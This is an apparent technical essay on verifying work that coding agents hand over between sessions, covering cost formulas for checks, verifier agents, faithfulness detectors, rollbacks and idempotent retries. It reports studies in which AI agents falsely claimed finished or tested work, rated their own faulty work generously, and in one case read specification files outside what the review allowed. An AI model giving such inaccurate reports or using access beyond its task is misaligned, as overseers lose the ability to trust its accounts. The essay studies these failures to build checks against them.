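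The two-check result makes the rule look more precise than it is, because an agent that picks two of three warnings at random will include the outdated one two-thirds of the time. With only one check, agents that followed the rule found the outdated warning in 43.7% of episodes, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. The rate ranged from 12% to 96% across models, and two of the six did worse than chance. An agent can use the rule to find warnings that matter for its decision, but not to determine which of them are out of date.

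Nakayashiki also designed the store so that the outdated warning concerned the most tempting action. In a real project, the outdated warning may concern something else, and an agent that follows the rule could use both checks on warnings that still hold. The agents had only six memories and could always get the current record with a single request, which is rarely possible in practice. The study doesn't show how often warnings go out of date in real projects. If they seldom do, it could be reasonable to use most checks elsewhere.

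### The warning about calendar provider B

Error C in the booking app, "Never use calendar provider B, it drops events," is the same kind of claim. The app doesn't use provider B, so no test of the app can reveal that the warning is out of date. An outdated prohibition can go unnoticed for as long as agents follow it, whereas a false claim that something works will probably cause a visible failure eventually.

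Suppose the next feature on the list lets users copy their bookings to a calendar. The agent has to choose a provider, so the warning now limits an action it is considering. Under Nakayashiki's rule, the agent should recheck the warning first. If the next feature were a new colour scheme, the agent could skip that check.

Unlike the archive in the experiment, the booking app's log contains only the original failure and no correction, so the agent has to try the service. It creates 100 events in a test account and reads them back, and all 100 arrive. If the provider still dropped one event in 20, the chance of that would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the warning is probably out of date. Ten events would have been much weaker evidence, since all ten would arrive about 60% of the time even if the fault remained. A test account may still behave differently from a busy live one.

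### Completion claims and admissions of failure

Knowing which kinds of report tend to be false helps the agent choose which of the 31 features recorded as done to recheck. The rule about prohibitions doesn't help with this choice.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. Five models worked on 25 tasks. For the ten tasks that called for a new agent and the five that called for raising an existing agent's score, the researchers compared each builder's final report with its actions, its files and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it, not if the delivered agent later failed tests the builder had never seen.

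| | New agents | Improved agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 admissions. If both kinds of report were equally likely to be unsupported, the chance that all nine would be completion claims is only 1.6%. That calculation assumes the reports are independent, but they aren't quite, because the same few models wrote them all. The sample is also small. Even if 13% of admissions were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about one time in 20.

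In four of the six unsupported reports on new agents, the builder claimed that code worked or had passed a check, but the code had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and that all the citations worked, one round after a judge had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

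These results suggest that an agent should check reports of success before reports of failure. In the booking app, it should check the 31 features marked as done before the nine marked as unfinished. It should start with any of the 31 that were changed after the last recorded test, since late edits caused some of the false reports in AgentSWE.

An admission can still mislead a later session. A note that the search page is broken was probably true when the agent wrote it, but another session may have repaired the page since. The warning about provider B was also accurate at first. Admissions can also be incomplete. In the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, some agents skipped files but mentioned no gap. It therefore makes sense to accept an admission provisionally and recheck it when the next task depends on it.

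### Weighing a check against its cost

When an agent chooses what to recheck, the harm a wrong claim could cause can matter more than how doubtful the claim looks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer's address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can send some routine printed documents to the address without checking it, but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

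A simple rule takes this into account. Let

- q be the chance that the claim is wrong,
- d the chance that the check detects the error if there is one,
- L the loss that the agent avoids by finding the error now, and
- c the cost of the check.

Without the check, the expected loss is qL. With it, the agent pays c and still suffers the loss if the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, so the expected total is c + q(1 − d)L. The check is worthwhile if this is less than qL, which simplifies to

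q × d × L > c.

Here are three claims from the booking app, with loss and cost in minutes of work. All the figures are invented.

| Claim and check | q | d | L | q × d × L | c | Check now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refunds work": refund a test purchase and look at the balance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 600 | 270 | 15 | Yes |
| "Never use calendar provider B": create and read back test events | 0.3 | 0.95 | 120 | 34 | 20 | Yes |
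| "The help page lists opening hours": open the page | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 3 | No |

The loss for refunds is high because the plan for the next sessions is to build cancellations on top of them, and customers might not get their money back. For the calendar, the loss is the extra work of using a less suitable provider. If no calendar feature were planned, that loss would be close to zero and the check could wait.

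If there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the agent can start with those that avoid the most expected loss per minute of checking. The refund check avoids 18 minutes of expected loss for each minute it takes, and the calendar check avoids less than two.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a rough guess is often enough. The refund check would be worthwhile even if the chance of an error were only 3%. The calendar check is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 17.5%, so a more optimistic guess would change the decision. The agent could start with q at about one in five, the rate of unfaithful claims implied by Yang and colleagues' figures, then raise it for a claim with no evidence and lower it for one backed by a recent test result. That rate comes from reports about fresh work, so it leaves out claims that have gone stale.

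The rule also favours checks that cover several claims at once. A login test gives evidence about every feature behind the login page, so the agent can add up the losses it would avoid on all of them. This is why a short smoke test is nearly always worth running. A separate verifier agent usually raises c, so it is worth using only if it also raises d enough to compensate.

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next, however uncertain the claim is. If the agent plans to replace the help page today regardless of what it contains, testing the old page first gains nothing. False alarms make a check less useful because someone has to investigate them, and the agent can include the expected time for this in c.

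In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) derive the same kind of rule with one more factor, the chance that the new work doesn't go wrong by itself. Removing an inherited fault helps less if the next agent will probably spoil the result anyway. In their model, a testing tool can also deteriorate unnoticed, so that d falls while c stays the same. The best response is then either an independent check with a higher c or no check, depending on the values. Anand and Singh tested this on simulated data and state that the results aren't evidence about agents in real use.

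### When neither checking nor acting is worthwhile

The rule above assumes that the agent will act unless a check finds a problem, but some actions are risky enough that it should consider not acting.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a claim is wrong and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the check confirms the claim, the chance that it is wrong falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 2.7%.

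If the loss from a mistake would be 100 times the loss from declining to act, the 2.7% risk that remains after a reassuring result is still too high. The agent should decline whatever the check shows, so running it is pointless. With these figures, checking stops being useful once the loss from a mistake exceeds 37 times the loss from declining. A more reliable check would raise that limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, as the possible loss grows, the best choice can move from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without checking.

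They also built a program that makes this choice before each action and re-evaluates it after every result. On a set of simulated tool-use tasks, its checks cost 33.9% less than those of a non-adaptive version with the same information, and neither version approved a harmful action. On a second set of tasks, a simpler form of the program cut the cost by 21.3% but completed slightly fewer tasks. The program was given each check's cost and reliability, which a session that inherits the booking app would have to estimate.

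### How often to run every test

The decision rule applies to a claim at one moment, but a project needs to run its full test suite repeatedly. Anand and Singh's model shows why. Suppose each session has a 5% chance of spoiling a piece of work and passes on any inherited fault it doesn't catch. Without checks, the chance that the work is faulty rises towards 100% over many sessions. If each session catches half of the inherited faults, that chance settles at about 9.5%.

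To find a sensible interval, suppose the harness runs the full suite at the end of every kth session. Let c now be the compute one full run takes, q the chance that a session introduces a new fault, and g the extra compute the repair takes for each session that the fault goes unnoticed.

One run every k sessions costs c/k per session. If the fault arises in the same session as the test run, it doesn't wait at all. If it arises one session earlier, it waits one session, and a fault from the first session of the cycle waits k − 1. The average wait is therefore (k − 1)/2 sessions. Since a new fault appears with probability q, the expected cost of delay per session is q g (k − 1)/2. Together,

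cost per session = c/k + q g (k − 1)/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/k² + q g/2 = 0, so the lowest cost is near

k = √(2c/(q g)).

For example, take a suite that costs 5 minutes to run and a 20% chance of a new fault in each session. These figures are invented too. If each session of delay adds 10 minutes to the repair, the formula gives k = 2.2. If it adds 50 minutes, k = 1. Since k has to be a whole number, it is worth comparing the actual costs:

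| Full suite runs | Cost per session if g = 10 | Cost per session if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every session | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Every second session | 3.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Every third session | 3.7 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Every fourth session | 4.3 minutes | 16.3 minutes |

With the less harmful delay, the harness should run the suite every second session, though every third would be almost as good. With the more harmful delay, it should run the suite every session. Because of the square root, an error in the estimates changes the interval by a smaller factor. If the true value of g is four times the guess, the best interval is half the one calculated from the guess.

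The formula assumes that the suite catches every fault. If it catches only half of them, q should include only the faults it can catch, which makes the best interval about 40% longer. A weak suite is worth running less often, and the project needs other checks for the faults it misses.

The work needed to repair a fault may also grow faster than the formula assumes, which is a reason to test more often than it suggests. If login breaks, there may be only one new page to correct after one session, but five sessions later several features may depend on the faulty code.

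Some sessions are also riskier than others. A fixed interval treats a session that only corrects spelling on the help page the same as one that changes settings shared by the whole app. A better approach is to run the full suite after any change to shared code and use the interval as an upper limit on the gap between full runs. The smoke test still runs at the start of each session because it takes so little time.

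### How little anyone has measured

Most projects would have to guess every number in these formulas. In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications about harnesses for coding agents. Zaninotto cites a test that ran one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, with success rates from 68% to 88%, and calls this about the only thing anyone has properly measured. The best and worst harnesses differ by five tasks, and the test compares whole harnesses, so it can't show what any single check contributes.

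KC and Budathoki measured the overhead of handoffs, and Nakayashiki measured how agents choose their checks. But both used controlled experiments, and neither shows how much routine opening checks save a working team.

Research papers often make harnesses hard to compare. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) examined 325 experiments and found only 15 that reported the exact version of every harness they ran. In 115 of the experiments, both the model and the harness changed, so either could have caused a better result.

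More is known about what developers and agents do than about whether it helps. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) analysed 285 agent instruction files from 150 repositories, but was designed to measure only how widely developers use such mechanisms. *VeeReview* (2026) found that the share of proposed code changes that came with tests ranged from 22.0% to 45.8% across five coding agents. The agents mostly worked in different repositories, so the difference may have little to do with the agents themselves. The study suggests an experiment requiring agents to include evidence of their checks, which would test the rule that a completion claim needs a record.

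Bradley Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering: Optimizing Code Generation and Verification*, advises teams to measure which checks are worth running by comparing time, tokens and human effort. Gibbs reports no measured savings and presents the approach as something for teams to test in their own work.

The booking app's harness could collect much of this itself by recording how long each check took, whether it found a fault, which session had caused the fault, and how long the repair took. The estimates would be rough at first. If full tests found new faults from four of the first 20 sessions, the best estimate of q would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. If the suite takes five minutes and each session of delay in finding a fault adds 10 minutes of work, the best schedule could be anything from a run every one or two sessions to a run about every four.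 This would be enough data to rule out running the suite once a month, but not to choose between every second and every third session.

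## Giving the check to a separate verifier agent

The booking app's notes now list refunds as "Built, unverified". Session 12 could test the refund button itself or ask a verifier agent to do it. A verifier agent is a separate agent with its own context that judges work it didn't produce. Using one keeps the screenshots and test output out of session 12's context window. It also means that the agent judging refunds isn't the one that has to build cancellations on top of them.

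### The procedure at a session boundary

The check comes after session 12 has read the notes and before it adds anything.

1. Session 12, or the harness, starts a fresh agent and gives it the requirement from the original plan, the current project and the claims to test.
2. For each claim, the verifier works out what a user or an outside system would see if the claim were true.
3. It runs its own checks and doesn't rely on old results.
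4. It returns a verdict on each claim ("confirmed", "refuted" or "not settled"), with the action it took, the output and the commit.
5. Session 12 reads the evidence and updates the notes. Only then does it build on the feature.

There is a good case against showing the verifier how the predecessor reasoned, because models rate work more favorably inside the conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how correct each patch was. In a fresh context, a patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed in about 99% of random pairings. That fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The ratings rose mainly for faulty patches. Telling a model that it had written the patch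 didn't cause the bias, so a fresh copy of the same model can judge the work fairly even if it is told where the work came from.

A few words of explanation can mislead a fresh reviewer too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a test of reviewer agents that includes a change to Selenium, a browser-testing project. Every model approved a faulty condition in the change because a code comment and the author's description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. The verifier should therefore get the predecessor's commands and their output as evidence, but not its explanations of why the work is correct.

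A verifier checking refunds needs the plan, because it has to decide whether they do what the plan requires. Without the plan, a button that only displays a success message could pass for a finished feature. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, withheld the original request from three reviewer models, and their average scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, too little to support a conclusion. Those reviewers were also looking for faults of any kind, rather than checking work against a plan.

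The verifier also shouldn't edit the project. If it repaired the refund button, it would be judging its own repair, and its verdict would describe a version that session 12 doesn't have. It needs to start the app, make test bookings and write small scripts, so it should work in a disposable copy with a test database. Telling it not to touch anything outside that copy may not be enough. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, asked models to review code without its specification and found that Gemini had read the specification files from the disk before answering. Zietsman then repeated the runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to those files.

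### Telling the verifier what counts as proof

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that a verifier given only a vague instruction, such as to check whether the output is good, will approve the output without really checking it.

Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show how to avoid this with a feature of Anthropic's hosted agent service. A writer agent drafts a document, and a fresh grader that can't see the writer's reasoning checks it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In their example, the writer had to produce a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. One criterion required the brief to give a charging company's profit or loss and cite the annual or quarterly report the company filed with the US financial regulator.

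The first draft cited a news article, and the grader rejected it. The second cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader opened it, saw that it was a press release the company had filed there, and rejected it too. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. The run took just under 13 minutes. The first draft would have met a criterion such as "covers a named company".

Nowicki and Bhat recommend that each criterion require the grader to produce evidence, such as a page it has opened or a line of code. They also suggest listing what the grader should ignore, since it may otherwise spend its time on style. For the booking app, "refund a test payment through the app and quote the refund entry from the payment provider's record" is a better criterion than "check that refunds work", which is too vague.

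This one run shows how the method works, but not how often it helps. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, this kind of grading raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

### A builder with a separate evaluator

The most detailed account of a verifier that uses a running application comes from an engineer at Anthropic, who in March 2026 described a system with three agents. A planner turned a short prompt into a full plan, a generator built the application, and an evaluator tested it.

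The engineer had separated the generator from the evaluator because agents overrated their own work. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can check an agent's claim that a page looks polished, but it also occurred in tasks with a clear right answer. Separating the roles didn't remove the problem, since the evaluator was also a language model and tended to be generous towards language models' output. But tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

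Before each stage of the build, the two agents agreed on what "done" would mean. For one stage, a game maker's level editor, they wrote 27 criteria. The evaluator then used Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the application as a user would, and tested the server's replies and the contents of the database. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator got a list of faults.

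The engineer gave the same prompt for a retro game maker to this system and to a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5. The system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's application looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the system's application, the engineer could move a character and play the game.

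It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the evaluator. The planner had also expanded the prompt into 16 features, so the two builds were based on different plans, and the comparison is a single pair of runs.

The evaluator's contribution is clearer in a later run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. Most of the time went to building, and the evaluator tested only after the generator had finished a version. It found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. By checking what the record button did, it also found that the button switched on and off but captured no sound, which is almost exactly the fault in the booking app's refund button.

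The evaluator needed several rounds of work to become this useful. In early runs, it found real faults, then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious faults. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. Even then, faults remained in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

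With the stronger model, Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for easier tasks because the generator could do them reliably by itself, but it was still valuable for work at the edge of the model's ability. A session that inherits work should decide whether to use a verifier by considering what the model that did the work could do reliably. If an older model built the refund page, session 12 should not skip the check just because its own model is strong.

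These evaluators worked during or just after a build, so we can only infer that they would help at the start of a session. The job is harder then in one way. Anthropic's evaluator could send faults back to a generator that was still working, while session 12's verifier has to check work from eleven earlier sessions whose agents are gone. But the verifier can focus on the few claims that the next task depends on.

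### FaithDetector, which reads the records

A verifier can also compare claims with the records of the work without running anything. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which does this, on GPT-6 Astra. Its procedure is based on known kinds of false claims and checked work reports better than a simple question did. FaithDetector takes a complete report and the record of the conversation and tool use that came before it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the record. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the evidence and gives a reason.

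Yang and colleagues measured its performance with macro-F1. For one label, precision P is the share of the detector's labels that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It gives the rarer label, "unfaithful", as much weight as the common one, so a detector can't score well by calling everything faithful.

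In a test on 419 reports, the simple question served as the baseline, and both methods used the same model and records.

| | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

The detector performs worse than its headline figure of 93% on unfaithful claims, which matter most to a successor. If notes contained 100 claims and 20 were unfaithful, the measured rates imply that it would find about 17 of the 20, miss about three, and wrongly flag about two faithful claims.

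In one report, an agent described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the baseline missed. But it also rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file. An agent that starts from FaithDetector's verdicts should therefore expect a few unnecessary rechecks.

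Reading the records doesn't require a browser or a test account, but it can't replace checking the project itself. FaithDetector would probably flag "Refunds work", but it couldn't establish whether a refund actually moves money. It should pass "All tests pass" and the warning about calendar provider B, because both were true when written. It would miss the interrupted migration because no claim mentions it.

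### How many faults reviewers miss

The best measurements of verifiers come from code review, in which an agent examines a proposed change and lists its faults. Two 2026 benchmarks test reviewers on changes that introduced faults developers later confirmed, and measure how often the reviewers find those faults.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes from open-source Python projects. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the known faults. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A reviewer can therefore make useful comments on a change and still miss an important fault.

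Newer models do much better. On the 1,000 open-source tasks in CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 named the known fault among its first five findings 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2 differ in their tasks as well as the models tested. GPT-5 mini, the only model in both, found about 44% of the faults in CRBugBench and at most 34% in CR-Bench-v2.

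Even so, Opus 5 missed more than a quarter of the faults in popular public projects. Detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on the private code of a large company, where finding the faults more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Larger changes were also harder to review, so a verifier should probably check one feature at a time rather than eleven sessions of work at once.

Most misses were failures of judgement. Across the six strongest models, the reviewer opened the file with the fault in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the fault in only 56.2%. Reviewers mostly read and searched, and ran code in 8% of their turns. When Opus 5 ran code, it sometimes found what other models had missed. In a video-downloading project, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on nine of them and found that it worked on only two.

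False alarms are harder to count, because a reviewer may report a real fault that nobody had recorded. In Song's experiment, about 30% of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error. The rest counted as false alarms, but some may have been real faults in the original work, so the true false-alarm rate could be well below 70%.

### Why two copies can miss the same fault

If one verifier misses too many faults, a project can add a second. The second helps less if it misses the same faults as the first.

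Suppose that a fraction s of faults is invisible to every copy of a model, perhaps because its training never covered the relevant rule. Each copy also misses a fraction m of the remaining faults by chance, independently of the other copy. Both copies miss all of the invisible faults. They both miss one of the others with probability m × m, so together they miss

s + (1 − s)m².

With invented values of s = 0.3 and m = 0.2, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 33%. With no shared blind spots, it would be 4%. Further copies hardly help:

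| Copies | Missed if s = 0.3 | Missed if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 4% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 30% | Almost none |

A different model helps if its blind spots are different. Suppose a second model also misses 44% of faults by itself, but shares only a third of the first model's blind spots. Then 10% of faults are invisible to both models, 20% only to the first, 20% only to the second, and 50% to neither. If each model also misses 20% of the faults it can detect, together they miss 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 20%, compared with 33% for two copies of one model.

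Song tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). If the two models' misses had been independent, the two reviews would have found about 64%, so the models seem to share some blind spots too.

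The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched findings to errors partly by comparing words with descriptions in Korean, and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

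*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models were most useful when verifying answers from other model families and least useful when verifying their own. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own family. This agrees with Song's result, though none of the tasks involved checking software.

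CRBugBench offers less support for mixing models. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the faults. Pooling three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, and pooling three by different models gave 59.8%. Two of the models in the mixed pool came from OpenAI, so they may have missed similar faults. Either kind of pooling cost about three and a half times as much as one review. A single review with a prompt that asked for more thorough findings caught 62.7% of the faults, more than either pool, and cost slightly less than the ordinary review. For a project with a limited budget, a better prompt is the first thing to try.

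The models a project might use can all miss the same fault. Zietsman planted faults in five functions that broke only industry-specific rules, and had each of four AI reviewers examine every function five times. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and none of its 20 reviews found the fault. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule in all five of its reviews, while Gemini found the fault every time.

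Tests written from the actual rules caught all five faults, which isn't surprising because Zietsman knew where the faults were and aimed the tests at them. The experiment still shows that another reviewer can't supply a requirement it hasn't seen. If the developers of the booking app have promised refunds within 24 hours and no agent has seen that promise, adding verifiers won't reveal that the app breaks it, but adding a line about it to the requirements might.

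### The verifier tests a refund

To test the refund claim, the verifier gets a copy of the booking app connected to the payment provider's test system, and the requirement that customers who cancel a paid booking get their money back.

The verifier first checks that the test system would show a refund. It charges a test customer 20 euros, issues a refund directly through the provider, and sees the refund appear in the payment record. Then it makes a new booking for the same price and presses the refund button in the app. The page displays "Refund successful", but even after ten minutes the payment record lists only the second charge and no second refund. The provider's log of incoming requests contains no refund request from the app.

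The verifier returns "refuted", which proves error A, and attaches the two payment records, the request log and the commit it tested. Because this evidence comes from the payment provider, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the verifier tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the refund page. Session 12 can open the payment record itself before changing the status of refunds from "unverified" to "failed".

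## Acting on failed checks and unfinished outside actions

Session 12 found a broken login, a refund button that doesn't move any money, a half-converted database, and a warning about calendar provider B that is probably out of date. It now has to act on these findings, and some of the fixes need a person's permission.

### Repair, go back, move on or ask

When a check fails, an agent should first make sure the failure is real, since an unreliable test can fail by chance. It can then repair the fault before doing other work, return to the last version that passed, reopen the item and work on something else, or ask a person.

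Repairing first makes sense when later work depends on the broken part and the agent knows the cause. Both are true of the login fault, because most features are behind the login page and the agent has traced the fault to one commit. Git can revert that commit and keep the other eight. Before reverting it, the agent should find out why an earlier session changed the setting, in case something else now relies on it.

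Going further back is better when the agent can't find the cause or its repairs keep failing. *HerAgent* (2026), for example, describes a harness that installs the software a project needs. The harness first tries to repair the failed step a limited number of times. If no attempt works, or the evidence points to an earlier step, it restores the checkpoint from just before that step and continues from there.

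Experiments with *AgentRewind* support going back once an agent is stuck. The researchers took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row, and restarted each from identical copies. Agents that carried on solved 8% of the tasks, while agents that could return to an earlier point solved 30%. This comparison favours going back, because carrying on had already failed in every run. But going back also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the researchers didn't select for such failures. It solved 83.1% of tasks there, compared with 78.7% for carrying on. Starting from scratch with notes on the earlier attempts solved 70.8%.

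A full restart can do worse than returning to the point just before a mistake. In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it carried on, it couldn't recreate them exactly. When it restarted, it got the files back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. When it returned to the moment before it ran the program, it kept both the repairs and the files.

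If a fault is contained, the agent can reopen the item and work on something else. Session 12 can mark refunds as failed and build the calendar feature, as long as it doesn't start on cancellations, which depend on refunds. It can treat an inconclusive check the same way, leaving the item "unverified".

An agent should leave the decision to a person if the requirements are unclear, if it lacks access, or if a mistake would be hard to undo. But asking too early can leave a repair undone. Chen and colleagues made tools fail for just two calls and looked at 24 runs in which the file editor failed first. In ten of them, the agent asked for help and delivered no repair. In the other 14, it retried the editor or used the command line, and eight of those repairs passed the hidden tests. An agent should therefore retry a failed tool, or try another one, before it asks for help.

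### Correcting the notes without erasing the old claim

If session 12 simply deleted "Refunds work", a later session might find the commit titled "Fix refunds" and put the claim back. It is safer to keep the old sentence, mark it as withdrawn and add the evidence against it:

| Status now | Old claim | Correction by session 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | "Refunds work" (session 7) | The button sends no refund request; see the payment provider's log. Don't build cancellations yet. |
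| Superseded | "All tests pass" (session 9) | A later settings change broke login. Session 12 undid the change, and login works again. |
| Probably out of date | "Never use calendar provider B, it drops events" | 100 of 100 test events arrived. Nobody has tried a busy live account. |

The status comes first so that an agent doesn't read the old claim and stop there. The notes should also describe repairs that failed. In the AgentRewind experiments, agents solved 87.8% of tasks when they went back with a summary of the abandoned attempt, but only 51.2% without one.

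### When the result of an outside action is unknown

Undoing a commit doesn't reverse outside actions such as a payment, an email or a change to a live database. These actions are hardest to handle when their result is unknown. Suppose an agent asks a payment provider to charge a customer and gets no answer. The provider may never have received the request, it may have charged the customer but its answer got lost, or the request may still be on its way. Sending the request again is right in the first case but charges the customer twice in the other two.

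Many services prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with its request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result and doesn't repeat the action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine such keys with a check before every retry. With steps for partial and duplicate effects added, the procedure for a successor is:

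1. Query the outside system without changing anything. Check the whole intended effect, because an invoice can exist and still show the wrong amount.
2. If the effect is there, record it and don't repeat the action. If only part of it is there, do only the missing part.
3. If the effect is absent, send the request again with the original key.
4. If the answer is unclear, wait and query again. If it stays unclear, or the service doesn't accept keys, ask a person.
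5. If the action happened twice or shouldn't have happened, compensate for it where possible, for example by refunding the extra charge. Otherwise, tell a person.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. Nine models worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, in 25,930 trials. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of trials, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models repeated it in 56% of trials, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent it again.

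Li proves that an agent can't solve this problem just by checking whether the request took effect. An agent that always completes the task after a request is lost must at some point send the request again. A slow request looks exactly like a lost one until it takes effect, so if the delay is long enough, the agent will resend that one too.

Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of trials, and each trial took about 50 minutes of simulated time. Having a program attach a key to every action gave the right result in 94% of trials, in a minute and a half. A session that starts hours after a crash has an advantage, since most slow requests should have finished by then.

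A key protects the customer from duplicates only if the retry reuses it. None of 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and the time period, so a new session with a new identity would compute a different key. The harness should therefore log the key before sending the request, and the successor should copy it from the log. The successor should also check how long the service stores keys.

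The successor can't rely on the notes to reveal a duplicate, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials that had a duplicate. To check a payment, the agent in session 12 should count the charges, not just confirm that one exists.

Asking a person worked well when agents did it. Some of Li's simulated actions left nothing an agent could look up. When one of these went wrong, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of trials and caused duplicates in 13%, compared with about 30% for actions they could look up but that had no key. The operator always knew what had happened and answered in 15 simulated minutes, but real operators may not know or may take longer.

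### Finishing the migration

The same procedure applies to Error D, the migration that the log showed as unfinished. Suppose the migration converts each booking's start time from local time to UTC, the international reference time, and adds a "Z" to mark it as converted. The figures below are invented.

1. The agent makes sure that the migration isn't still running. The database lists its active commands, and none comes from the script.
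2. It counts the bookings. Of 4,000, 2,600 are in the new format and 1,400 in the old one. Customers made 90 of the 1,400 after the crash, because the app kept taking bookings.
3. It reads the script, which doesn't check for the "Z". Running it again from the beginning would shift 2,600 start times a second time.
4. It compares the ways out. Restoring the backup from before the migration would lose the 90 new bookings. Converting the 2,600 back would keep them, but the planned features need the new format. The agent decides to finish the migration.
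5. It changes the script to skip any time that ends in "Z", so each booking is converted only once however often the script runs. It tries this on a copy of the database and compares the result with the backup.
6. It asks a developer for permission to pause the app for ten minutes, run this version of the script on the live database, and switch the app to the new format.
7. It logs the start, runs the script and counts again. Once no booking remains in the old format, it logs the finish and adds an entry that closes the interrupted migration.

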